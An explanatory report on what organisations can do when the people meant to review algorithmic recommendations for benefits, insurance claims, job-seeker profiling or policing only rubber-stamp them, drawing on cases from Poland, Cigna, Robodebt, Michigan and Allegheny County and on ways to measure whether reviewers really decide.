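# Fallback procedures for algorithmic decisions when human reviewers do not exercise real discretion

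## What is a human reviewer meant to add, and what is a fallback?

Public bodies, banks, hospitals and employers use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a treatment or a job interview. Many laws and safety policies allow this only if a person reviews what the system proposes. Lawyers and engineers call that person a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require some human oversight or involvement. The review protects people only if the reviewer exercises judgment, and some reviewers sign off without doing so. A fallback is a procedure that an organisation sets in advance for that situation.

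An imaginary benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a month. For each one, its computer system produces a recommendation that a human sees before anyone decides. A recommendation can be a score, a ranking or a proposed outcome, but in this example it is either "grant" or "refuse". Five per cent of the recommendations, or 500 a month, are wrong.

### From recommendation to decision

When a claimant applies, the system takes data from the application and other records, infers what the claimant is due, and shows a reviewer a proposed outcome. The reviewer approves or changes it. The agency then sends a letter and starts, stops or withholds a payment, and the claimant may appeal.

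The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that by the time a reviewer sees a recommendation, the system has already determined which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them. An organisation may also send only some of its cases to a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight then depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Its evidence is an experiment on AI in public services that tested the routing of cases but did not observe reviewers. In the benefits agency, every case reaches a reviewer.

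A human reviewer should bring discretion, which is the power and duty to choose between outcomes on the facts of the case. A review is nominal when a person formally approves a decision without forming their own judgement. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls this "ceremonial" review and contrasts it with substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "fictional human oversight" and describe organisations that keep reviewers but lose the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations.

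An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers change, and the catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they correct. The same override rate can accompany very different catch rates. If the agency's reviewers correct all 500 wrong recommendations and leave the others alone, the override rate is 5% and the catch rate is 100%. If they approve everything, both rates are zero and 500 people get a wrong decision. If they override 500 cases at random, the override rate is again 5%, but they correct only about 25 wrong recommendations, so the catch rate is also 5%. The other 475 overrides replace right decisions with wrong ones. The agency then makes about 950 wrong decisions that month, nearly twice as many as it would have made without reviewers.

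Good reviewers will therefore usually agree with the system. A flawless reviewer in this agency would agree in 9,500 of 10,000 cases. Whether an approval is nominal depends on how the reviewer reached it. The EDPS considers a decision to be in effect automated if the person accepted the output mainly because a machine produced it. Accepting it for that reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence. An official who reads the payslips, works out the entitlement and arrives at the system's answer has made a decision.

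Both kinds of approval look the same in the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends documenting the reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. Never disagreeing is more suspicious. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write, defend and test software, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That seems right for the agency's whole month, but it is too strong for one person over a short run, because a conscientious reviewer with 50 files has about an 8% chance of seeing no wrong recommendations.

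### Three ways in which discretion goes missing

Sometimes the rules forbid reviewers to override the algorithm, and those rules need not be in a statute. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Anyone who read only the official description of the scheme would have thought the advisers had discretion.

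In other offices, reviewers may override the system, but their working conditions make this impracticable. The Polish advisers also had this problem. They had heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to depart from the system, and a display that made it hard to check the output against the individual case. In the benefits agency, spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 files a month would take about 1,670 hours, the full working time of a little over ten people. If the agency assigns two people, each file gets just under two minutes, and that staffing decision limits how much review takes place, regardless of what the agency's policy promises.

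Some reviewers also have the power to overrule a tool but do not use it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART, which graded suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias. Its evidence is weaker than that claim suggests, because officers would also frequently agree with a good tool.

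Some cases can fairly be described as either unused power or impossible working conditions. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, many staff processed debt notices without proper review. According to the EDPS, staff understood enough to override the system and in theory had the power to do so, but management set targets for the number of notices.

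The right remedy depends on why the reviewer isn't exercising discretion. Training may help a reviewer who defers out of habit, but it won't help one whose manager has banned overrides. Passing the file to a second reviewer who works under the same ban or has the same two minutes adds a signature without adding a real review. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, names four conditions for effective oversight that can serve as a checklist: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks. The list fits automation bias less well, since a reviewer with good intentions can still defer to a machine.

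### Fallbacks and their triggers

A case-level fallback applies to a single decision whose review was nominal. The agency might, for instance, order an independent re-decision, in which another person decides the case afresh without seeing the system's recommendation or the first outcome. A system-level fallback applies to all use of the system when its reviewers are not exercising real discretion. The agency might limit the system to simple claims or switch it off.

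Both kinds of fallback need a trigger, the measured condition that activates them. For a single case, the trigger could be an approval that the reviewer gave without opening the supporting documents. For the system, it could be a low catch rate on seeded cases, which are cases with a known wrong recommendation that the agency places among the real ones. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 seeded cases and do about as well on real ones, about 400 of the month's 500 wrong recommendations become decisions. Re-deciding the few approvals that looked suspicious would leave most of those 400 in place, so a case-level fallback cannot replace a system-level one.

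Somebody also has to act when the condition occurs. In *LAAF*, an escalation pathway consists of triggers, named parties and response times. *Beyond accuracy* advises public bodies and their suppliers to record who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

### What the reviewer is there to do

None of this settles which fallback is right, because reviewers have more than one job. Crootof and colleagues identify nine. Five matter more here: correcting errors, justifying the outcome, respecting the person affected, carrying responsibility and slowing the process. The other four are taking over when a system breaks down, showing that someone has responded to worries about automation, keeping a person employed (the "warm body" role) and helping users deal with the system.

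Most people expect a human reviewer to correct the system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check. If they didn't answer, it took money from their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and review with a 44% error rate is hardly a working safeguard. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

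Reviewers are also meant to correct recommendations that are sound in general but wrong for one person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that assumes a blood transfusion will be available if needed, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who objects to transfusions. Reviewers are meant to correct bias against whole groups too, but this is probably harder for someone who sees files one at a time.

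Justifying the outcome means giving reasons that the person can accept or contest. To do this, the reviewer must understand how the system reached its recommendation, because otherwise the explanation is a rationalisation after the fact. On Crootof and colleagues' analysis, the reviewer does not need the power to change the recommendation.

Respect for the person is harder to define. Some argue that human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane. A weaker claim, which Crootof and colleagues suggest may be more palatable, is that the human helps by doing something for the person, such as considering individual circumstances or hearing an objection. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further, arguing that one must ask not only whether the caseworker judges soundly but also whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape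 the judgement. On that view, a review can fail even when the decision is entirely correct.

A reviewer can fairly be held responsible when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise they become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect. Human review can also be useful for slowing the process where speed causes the harm. For example, regulators could require human approval of each high-frequency trade.

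A nominal review leaves different things undone depending on the job, and what the agency should do next differs accordingly.

| Job | What the reviewer needs | Fallback in the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Evidence to check, and power to change the outcome | Independent re-decision of the case; audit and repair of the system if the catch rate is low |
| Justifying the outcome | Insight into how the system reached it | A statement to the claimant of the actual grounds, including the system's part |
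| Respecting the person | Time to hear the claimant, and freedom to respond | A chance to contest the decision before someone who can change it |
| Carrying responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time | The agency and the managers who designed the review answer for the decision |
| Slowing the process | Authority to hold a case back | A fixed waiting period, or a daily limit on decisions |

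Most entries in the right-hand column are adapted from substitutes that Crootof and colleagues propose for cases where having a human in the loop is not worthwhile: audits and performance metrics for correction, disclosure of reasons for justification, rights to contest for dignity, and rules that make companies bear the costs of harmful technology for accountability. The waiting period and the daily limit extend their argument.

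A fallback is wasted effort if it does not supply what the human reviewer was meant to add. If a second official re-decides a claim from the papers without involving the claimant, the amount may now be right, but the claimant has still had no reasons and no hearing. A sympathetic interview with an official who cannot alter the result lets the claimant be heard but leaves any error in the amount uncorrected.

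Legislators seldom state what a human reviewer is meant to do. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, writing in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), find that EU technology law repeatedly adds humans as safeguards without clearly explaining what their involvement achieves or whether it should be judged by decision quality, error rates or something else. An agency that wants a workable fallback will often have to write its own description of the reviewer's job.

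### How the word entered policy

The term "fallback" is best known from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had already called for a "fall back plan" in its April 2019 ethics guidelines.

The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* sets out the last of the Blueprint's five principles. Under this principle, people who want to opt out of an automated system should have a human alternative where appropriate, and people should get timely human consideration when the system breaks down, makes an error or produces a result they wish to contest. The human is thus the fallback for the machine. Nominal review poses the reverse problem, because the human stage has failed and the machine's output stands.

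The White House text also addresses human failure. In one of its examples, a patient could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system. The text calls for recurring training against automation bias, continuing assessment of the human part of the process, and governance bodies able to change it. When a human overrules a decision, the new outcome must enter every component of the system, and the organisation must undo the consequences of the old one. Any fallback should meet this practical requirement. However, the text sets no measured trigger and does not specify what happens to a decision that a human reviewer merely signed.

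The Blueprint was never binding, and it is now historical material in the Biden White House archive. The Trump administration issued its own guidance to federal agencies in a memorandum on 3 April 2025. For high-impact uses of AI, the memorandum requires agencies to provide a fail-safe where practicable, and timely human review with a chance to appeal where appropriate. A use can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

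## How often do reviewers follow a wrong recommendation, and why?

Nobody can give a single rate for how often reviewers follow wrong recommendations. An organisation can measure this only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. Most published figures from real offices measure something easier, such as how often reviewers agree with the system or how long they spend on a case. In experiments, researchers know the right answer, but the cases are usually simulated and the participants are often not professionals.

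### Poland's job centres

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe Poland's algorithm for sorting job seekers into three categories, which officials called profiles. The software assigned each person a profile based on their scored answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from existing records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A client counsellor asked the other sixteen questions in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. About a third of unemployed people got the third profile, which shut them out of most employment programmes, and nobody could appeal against a profile.

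According to the ministry's figures, counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. Both figures can be true because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so a rate of 0.58% means one or two changes each. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas, gives an early figure of just under 1%.

These figures leave out much of what counsellors did, because counsellors influenced the result before the software calculated it. The list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. With a homeless client, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the missing address was the only problem, and a lack of self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to look for a related difficulty on the list. Some counsellors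 made sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska later found, in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and worked around it without openly correcting it.

The override rate therefore understates the counsellors' influence. That influence did not necessarily help the unemployed, since a counsellor who steers homeless people into the third profile uses discretion to cut them off from support. A national average also hides differences between offices. In GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), Niklas reports that many staff left the final decision to the computer. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to meet the client's expectations.

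None of these figures measures how many profiles were wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Given these criticisms, it seems unlikely that the profiles were right more than 99% of the time, but the criticisms don't establish an error rate. The government abandoned profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set the scope of the data by statute.

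### Cigna's claim denials

In many US states, a health insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds only after a doctor has reviewed it. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to pick out claims whose diagnosis codes or other details did not meet its coverage policy for the treatment. A doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director then signed off on the denial.

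Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed. Former employees told the reporters that the medical directors saw no patient records.

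One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. A doctor had suspected that his patient, Nick van Terheyden, lacked vitamin D, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden is a physician himself, and the denial looked to him like a clinical judgement by someone who knew nothing about him.

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in a federal court in California. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) summarises each side's case. The plaintiffs allege that doctors rubber-stamped denials in batches without evaluating each patient's claim. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argues that it wouldn't support the plaintiffs' claims anyway. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says they could rely on policies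 based on medical research, and would reverse a denial on appeal if someone showed that the treatment was necessary.

The dispute is partly about how much discretion the denials required. If a coverage policy lists the diagnoses for which Cigna pays for a vitamin D test, comparing a code with the list takes little discretion, and a careful doctor would nearly always agree with the software. But if the doctor has to decide whether this patient needed the test, spending 1.2 seconds without the file is not a review. In either case, the average time is not enough to tell how many denials were wrong.

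No court has yet decided which description is right. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that he found none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denial of benefits. He let them pursue two other claims, that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and that it broke California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition claim relies on a California statute that, according to the plaintiffs, requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary.

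The judge had already dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, and in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August the parties agreed to dismiss another. His dismissal leaves one named plaintiff, instead of two, with a surviving unfair-competition claim. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, records that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class of patients and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's opposition. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

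### What an agreement rate can show

Reviewers cannot correct more recommendations than they override, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the share of recommendations that are wrong. At Poland's override rate of 0.58%, this maximum falls quickly as the assumed share of wrong profiles rises.

| Assumed share of profiles that were wrong | Highest possible catch rate through overrides |
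|---|---|
| 0.58% | 100% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 5% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2.9% |

The counsellors could have corrected at least half of the wrong profiles by overriding them only if no more than 1.16% of profiles were wrong. Such a low error rate seems unlikely for a tool that sorted people by 24 answers, most of them collected in a few minutes. However, the figures include only open overrides, so they miss any corrections counsellors made by choosing answers that would produce the right profile.

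There is no corresponding minimum, because the reviewers may be changing only recommendations that were right. An organisation also can't tell from an agreement rate whether the recommendation influenced the reviewers. To find out, it needs a comparison, such as decisions made without the recommendation, or seeded cases.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), a survey of oversight policies, notes that European and British data protection guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. Under this guidance, if people agree with the algorithm too often, the decisions should count as solely automated, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. The worry is reasonable, but reviewers who must disagree a certain number of times can do so without looking at the evidence.

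### Reviewers who do override

Research on the London police comes closer to measuring deference to wrong recommendations. Green cites research in which officers using live facial recognition in public places judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. The city's police chief has said that the system there is wrong 96% of the time. If so, investigators need to reject about 24 of every 25 matches.

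Courts in many parts of the United States use risk assessments, which predict whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date, to inform decisions on release before trial. Studies from several jurisdictions, also cited by Green, found that judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Departing from the score isn't automatically a mistake, because a judge has to weigh things it leaves out, but the difference by race is much harder to defend.

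Overrides can make results worse when right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the reviewers in the imaginary benefits agency correct 40% of the month's 500 wrong recommendations, or 200. If they also change 200 of the 9,500 right ones, or about 2.1%, the total number of errors stays the same. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one, so reviewers reduce the number of errors only if they change wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate at which they change right ones. If only 1% are wrong, they must do so at more than 99 times the rate. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly refusing someone's rent money could easily do more harm than wrongly granting it.

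In 2020, De-Arteaga and co-authors found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of an algorithm's errors. The algorithm, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of neglect or abuse. Staff see the prediction when they decide which reports to investigate. Green mentions this result in half a sentence and contrasts it with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny result deserves more weight than Green gives it, because the staff were professionals making real decisions with the tool.

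Reviewers don't always follow recommendations. The London officers trusted their system too much, while the judges often departed from theirs. Both groups seem to have had difficulty telling a good recommendation from a bad one. Green reports the same pattern in experiments, where participants discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice. Algorithmic advice could still make people's predictions more accurate on average, but their decisions about when to depart from it were typically wrong.

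### Why reviewers approve without judging

Most earlier research attributed reviewers' acceptance of wrong recommendations to the limits of human attention and reasoning. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, argues that this leaves out the reviewer's circumstances, which it groups under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Both kinds of cause are present in the cases above.

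**Attention and automation bias.** Automation bias can lead an official in the benefits agency to overlook a missing payslip because the system raised no alert, or to refuse a claim as recommended although the payslip in the file proves that the claimant qualifies. Experts make these errors too. Training reduces some aspects of the bias, but the studies Green reviews found that it persisted even when people had explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Repetition probably makes the bias worse, as it may for people who approve the actions of AI agents one after another.

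A recommendation can also change what a reviewer pays attention to. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. People often don't notice this influence, so asking them whether they relied on the score is not a reliable way to find out.

Green found little support for the idea that systems should explain their recommendations. In several studies, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and they sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. In one study, they increased this trust even though they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Making a model's workings visible also reduced people's ability to detect its mistakes. These studies date from 2021 or earlier and mostly concern predictive tools. There is some reason to expect the same problem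 with language models, because they can attach a fluent explanation to almost any answer, but that is an extrapolation.

Too little time is one reason reviewers follow wrong recommendations. In December 2014, the average profiling interview in Poland lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions. Niklas names lack of time as the main reason staff seldom overrode the profiling result. Time pressure is easier to establish than automation bias because an organisation can compare the time available with the time a proper review takes. More time would not be enough if reviewers used it to confirm what the system had proposed.

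**Reviewers may have no information beyond the recommendation.** If the former Cigna employees are right, the company's doctors did not see the patient's history, so they could not have found a reason in it to pay, however long they took. They could check only whether the software had applied the coverage policy correctly. Missing information can't be the whole explanation for nominal review, though. Polish counsellors met unemployed people in person and could learn things the questionnaire didn't cover, yet they changed very few profiles. Many of those interviews took place in open-plan or shared offices, where a client might not want to mention an addiction or a prison sentence.

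**Disagreeing can take more work than agreeing.** Polish counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. Accepting a profile required no justification and triggered no warning. A former Cigna doctor described denying claims as "click and submit". When reviewers are short of time, even a small difference in effort could lead them to accept the recommendation in many borderline cases. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, yet its staff corrected many errors. Perhaps having to give reasons discourages overrides mainly when reviewers are already rushed or afraid of being second-guessed.

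**Blame for a wrong override.** Polish staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The fear was reasonable, since the ministry could see every change and check the reasons for it. A counsellor who replaced a good profile with a bad one left a signed record of the mistake, while one who accepted a bad profile had only done what everyone else did. Following a wrong recommendation can also bring blame. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, and the software companies blamed the people who had used the match. But this happened after the error had become public, and a reviewer who expects most errors to stay hidden will still find it safer to accept the recommendation.

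**Loss of skill.** People who no longer do a task tend to get worse at it. Green takes this point from Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which also describes how automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder. Other studies found that automation weakened operators' sense of control and responsibility. In the benefits agency, an official who once calculated entitlements by hand could spot an implausible amount, but a successor who has only approved the system's figures might not. The evidence from Poland and Cigna doesn't show whether reviewers there lost skill. If reviewers do lose skill, an organisation that tests them when it introduces a system will get a better result than it would a few years later.

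### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two kinds of controversial risk assessment in the United States. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to use bad algorithms.

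Twenty of the documents restrict or regulate decisions that a machine makes alone. At least as such laws are worded, an agency can avoid them by having a person sign the decision, so they may encourage the nominal review they were meant to prevent. Many also let people ask for a human to intervene after an automated decision, but by then the harm may have occurred, and many people won't know they can ask.

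Fourteen documents state that officials must keep their discretion. Green responds with evidence that police, judges and experimental participants had discretion and mostly used it badly. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely, but they suggest three ingredients: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information. Green replies that people who can disagree tend to override in harmful ways, that explanations don't make them better at overriding, and that automation bias stops them from weighing all the information independently.

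A more general argument is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. The goals also conflict, since governments want an algorithm that applies rules consistently and a human reviewer who can depart from them. Green finds no policy that explains how a reviewer should balance these goals.

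The second flaw is that a promise of oversight makes people less critical of the algorithm. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may not alter sentences, and if it may alter them, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

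Oversight also shifts blame to frontline staff. Austria's employment service praised its profiling algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that makes both claims can take credit when the tool works and blame a caseworker when it fails. In the Detroit case, Green would hold the police chief and the vendors responsible, because they chose to use the system.

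### Does the argument hold?

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny's staff corrected many errors, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a human had reviewed them. Green also cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Green accepts that further research could improve oversight, but calls the extent of the improvement an open question. Still, the evidence suggests that an agency shouldn't assume its reviewers will catch errors until it has tested them.

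The value of review also depends on the alternative. A reviewer who catches one wrong recommendation in ten and leaves the right ones alone is a poor safeguard, but better than none. A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't prove that review is useless, and Green doesn't want to replace reviewers with full automation. But review with a low catch rate cannot justify using a tool that would otherwise be unacceptable.

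There is less evidence for the argument about legitimacy. In *Loomis*, Austria and Detroit, courts and officials used human involvement to defend an algorithm. But a researcher would have to compare places with and without oversight requirements to show that the requirements lead governments to adopt worse algorithms. The charge of circularity can also be answered. COMPAS scores could alter some sentences without having altered Loomis's, so the court could consistently find that the tool is useful and that it made no difference in his case. Green's stronger objection is that the court relied on judges to correct a tool whose quality it doubted.

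Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not make some systems acceptable. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance, and for them a more accurate system could be worse. They question whether the police should have the tool at all, and measuring catch rates cannot settle that.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision before adopting it. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm is; Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, whether the agency may use the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, the algorithm must have passed rigorous tests for the particular task, and outsiders must be able to examine its code, training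 data and development process.

People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the machine can do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement may worsen the results. In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from an algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. Much of the Cigna dispute is about where PxDx belongs in this scheme. Cigna says PxDx applies an evidence-based coverage policy, while the plaintiffs say each claim needed a doctor's individual judgement.

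An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must also show that they can. Green suggests experiments with laypeople first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who will use the tool. The agency should introduce the tool only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that reviewers can provide the oversight expected of them. It should then keep monitoring how staff use the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities, because judges' use of algorithms can change over time.

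The agency would then publish its justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Federal and state agencies could follow the "notice-and-comment" procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them. Both are precedents for this kind of review, but a council might still approve a weak study or lack the expertise to question it.

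The proposal fits the evidence better than a general requirement for a human in the loop, because reviewers did well in some settings and badly in others. Testing before adoption would catch a design like the one alleged at Cigna, in which doctors had no file to read. It is less suited to catching problems that develop later, such as a growing backlog or a manager who starts to discourage overrides. For those, the agency would need continued monitoring and a system-level fallback with its own trigger.

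## How can an organisation tell that its reviewers are not deciding?

An agency checking its reviewers will usually start with records its software already keeps, such as how often reviewers override the algorithm's recommendations and how long each file stays open. These records can show that a proper review was impossible or very unlikely. The agency learns more from re-decisions and seeded cases, which show how reviewers handle wrong recommendations.

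### Counting overrides

Suppose a reviewer at the imaginary benefits agency handled 1,000 files last month and made three overrides. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, that reviewer saw about 50 wrong ones. A competent reviewer who catches 70% of them would have made about 35 correct overrides, give or take six. The chance that such a reviewer would make three or fewer is about three in a trillion, so bad luck isn't a plausible explanation.

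The calculation depends on the 5% error rate, which a real agency may not know. If the true rate is lower, the same three overrides are much weaker evidence that reviewers are not deciding.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Correct overrides expected from a competent reviewer | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | about 3 in a trillion |
| 2% | 14 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 1% | 7 | 8% |
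| 0.5% | 3.5 | 54% |

If only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, three overrides a month is normal for a competent reviewer. The expected number of correct overrides depends on the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches, so a careless reviewer with a mediocre system can have the same count as a careful reviewer with an excellent one. A supplier's accuracy figure may not help, since the supplier may have measured it on other claimants or before the benefit rules changed.

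The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This rate is a reason to look more closely at how the officers decide, but it does not prove that they are not deciding, because a flawless reviewer in the benefits agency would have the same agreement rate.

An agency can compare its reviewers with one another even if it doesn't know the error rate. If it assigns files at random, all ten reviewers see about the same share of wrong recommendations. A reviewer with three overrides is clearly doing something different from nine colleagues who average 35, although the colleagues may be overriding too much. The comparison won't reveal a problem if all ten approve everything.

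### Time, reasons and appeals

Very short review times are good evidence that reviewers are not deciding, because nobody can read a 20-page file in five seconds. Longer times prove little, since a file may stay open while the reviewer does something else. Kasneci and Kasneci propose mean review time as one indicator of fictional oversight, but very different patterns of review can have the same mean. A reviewer who spends two minutes on every file has the same average as one who spends ten seconds on nine files out of ten and eighteen and a half minutes on the tenth. The second pattern could be sensible triage, or it could mean that nine claims in ten get only nominal review. The agency should look at the whole spread of times, and at whether the reviewer opened the documents that mattered most to the decision.

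A reviewer who gives the same paragraph of reasons for 400 refusals probably pasted it. But similar cases can justify the same reasons, and an office may supply approved wording to avoid legal mistakes. Varied reasons are weaker evidence of real review than they used to be, because a language model can write 400 different paragraphs without anyone opening a file. An organisation can learn more by checking whether the reasons mention a relevant fact that is in the file but not in the recommendation, such as the date a tenancy ended.

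Reversals on appeal are useful evidence because somebody has looked at the case again. If appeal bodies often reverse decisions that reviewers approved unchanged, the agency has a problem. A low number of reversals is little reassurance, because people who wrongly received a benefit don't appeal, and many who were wrongly refused don't know that they can. Suppose half of the month's 500 wrong recommendations are refusals, reviewers approve them all, and one claimant in twenty appeals. The agency will then see about a dozen successful appeals from 10,000 decisions, possibly months later. Some reversals will also rest on evidence that the reviewer could not have considered, because the claimant supplied it after the decision.

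### Re-deciding a random sample

To estimate the error rate, the agency can pick closed cases at random and have a different person decide each one again without seeing the algorithm's recommendation. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, someone who reads the recommendation before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

If 400 re-decisions reveal 20 wrong recommendations, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample) of about 3.3% to 7.6%. Even at 3.3%, a competent reviewer would make about 23 correct overrides in 1,000 files, so only three would still be strong evidence that reviewers are not deciding. The sample also shows how many of the 20 errors the original reviewers had corrected, but 20 is a small number to judge anyone by. Finding 100 wrong recommendations would take about 2,000 re-decisions, and their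 cost limits how often an agency can do this.

The EDPS advises organisations that review samples of a system's output to focus on high-risk and low-confidence cases. This is a good way to find errors, but the organisation must reweight the results before using them to estimate the overall error rate. Sampling cannot prevent harm from decisions that have already taken effect, and it can miss errors in the cases it leaves out.

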